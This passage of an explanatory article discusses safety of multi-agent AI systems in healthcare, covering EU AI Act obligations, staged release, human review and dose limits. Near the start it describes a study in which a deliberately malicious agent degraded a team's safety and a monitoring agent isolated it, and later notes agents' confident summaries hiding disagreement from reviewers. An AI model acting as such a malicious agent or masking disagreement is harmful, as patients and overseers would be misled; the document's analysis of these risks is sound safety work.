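These scores come from a single round of discussion. By the third round, the drop in the team with a central leader had grown from 6.0% to 17.2%, while decentralised teams remained stable. An approver who saw only the first-round results would have underestimated the risk of a central leader.

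Chen and colleagues then added an agent that gave the others a personality questionnaire, watched suspicious agents and isolated those that behaved dangerously. This brought average safety scores back to within 3% of normal. But the questionnaire tested for malicious traits, and the researchers had given the attacker those traits. The result does not show that the defence would catch a non-malicious agent that misread a scan.

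Each of the three studies tested models that are now several generations old or used benchmark questions rather than live care. They do not show how often current systems would injure patients, or how often a doctor would catch their errors.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Providers must analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The system must log events automatically and allow human oversight. Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, separate EU rules cover most incident reports.

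These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the current law for their date.

The Act has no separate testing rules for multi-agent systems, and its requirements have the same gaps as a safety case. A failure type that nobody could reasonably foresee falls outside the risk analysis. A silent failure may also go unreported, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when the provider learns of the incident.

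Other standards are voluntary. Reid and colleagues point to guidance on AI agents from the governments of Singapore and Australia, among others, and to AIUC-1, a private standard that requires adopters to log agents' actions in full. They also conclude that the field still needs standards for evaluating whole multi-agent systems.

### When use can come before full knowledge

Waiting until every failure type is known would rule out almost any complex technology. Most drug trials involve no more than a few thousand people, so rare side effects often become known only after approval. Advocates of earlier use can argue for treating agents the same way, with a narrow scope, human approval, staged release and monitoring.

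Narrowing a system's scope limits the ways it can fail and makes it easier to test. Reid and colleagues describe companies, some of them in regulated sectors such as finance, that use agents only for tasks such as extracting information from documents or answering routine queries. One agent may pass a query to a specialist agent, but it includes the full context, and usually only one agent is active at a time. This leaves few opportunities for emergent failure, but it also gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

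Human approval helps if the reviewer can see the original evidence and has enough time to check it. If a system recommends a wrong dose in 1% of cases and a pharmacist catches 95% of these errors, 1 patient in 2,000 will receive a wrong dose. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how many errors reviewers catch by adding known errors to their normal workload, but this doesn't show how well reviewers would recognise an unfamiliar type of error. A confident summary that hides a disagreement between agents may also mislead reviewers, so Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous AI recommendation as a hypothesis.

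Some safeguards work without anyone knowing why the agents failed. If the pharmacy's software rejects every dose above a safe maximum, it will stop an overdose whether the cause was a misread test, a false consensus or something nobody has thought of. Such limits are the best justification for using a system before all its failure types are known, but they can miss a dose that is below the maximum and still wrong for the patient.

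Staged release limits the number of people exposed while developers learn more. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend simulations, then tests in a realistic but isolated environment, then a closely supervised pilot, then full use with monitoring. A pilot with 300 patients and no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, so the pilot needs another safeguard, such as a doctor independently assessing every patient. The researchers also warn that close supervision can hide coordination problems until supervision is reduced.

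The case for early use is good when people can reverse the system's actions, errors become visible quickly, and independent safeguards limit the harm. It is much weaker when agents take actions faster than people can review them, or when the harm takes months to appear. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time, whereas many hospitals could install the same faulty update on the same day.

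Monitoring helps other organisations only if someone shares the results. Reid and colleagues report that public databases mostly contain failures that have already caused visible harm, while companies seldom publish the subtler ones they find internally. One developer can therefore know about a failure type that is missing from another's list of hazards.
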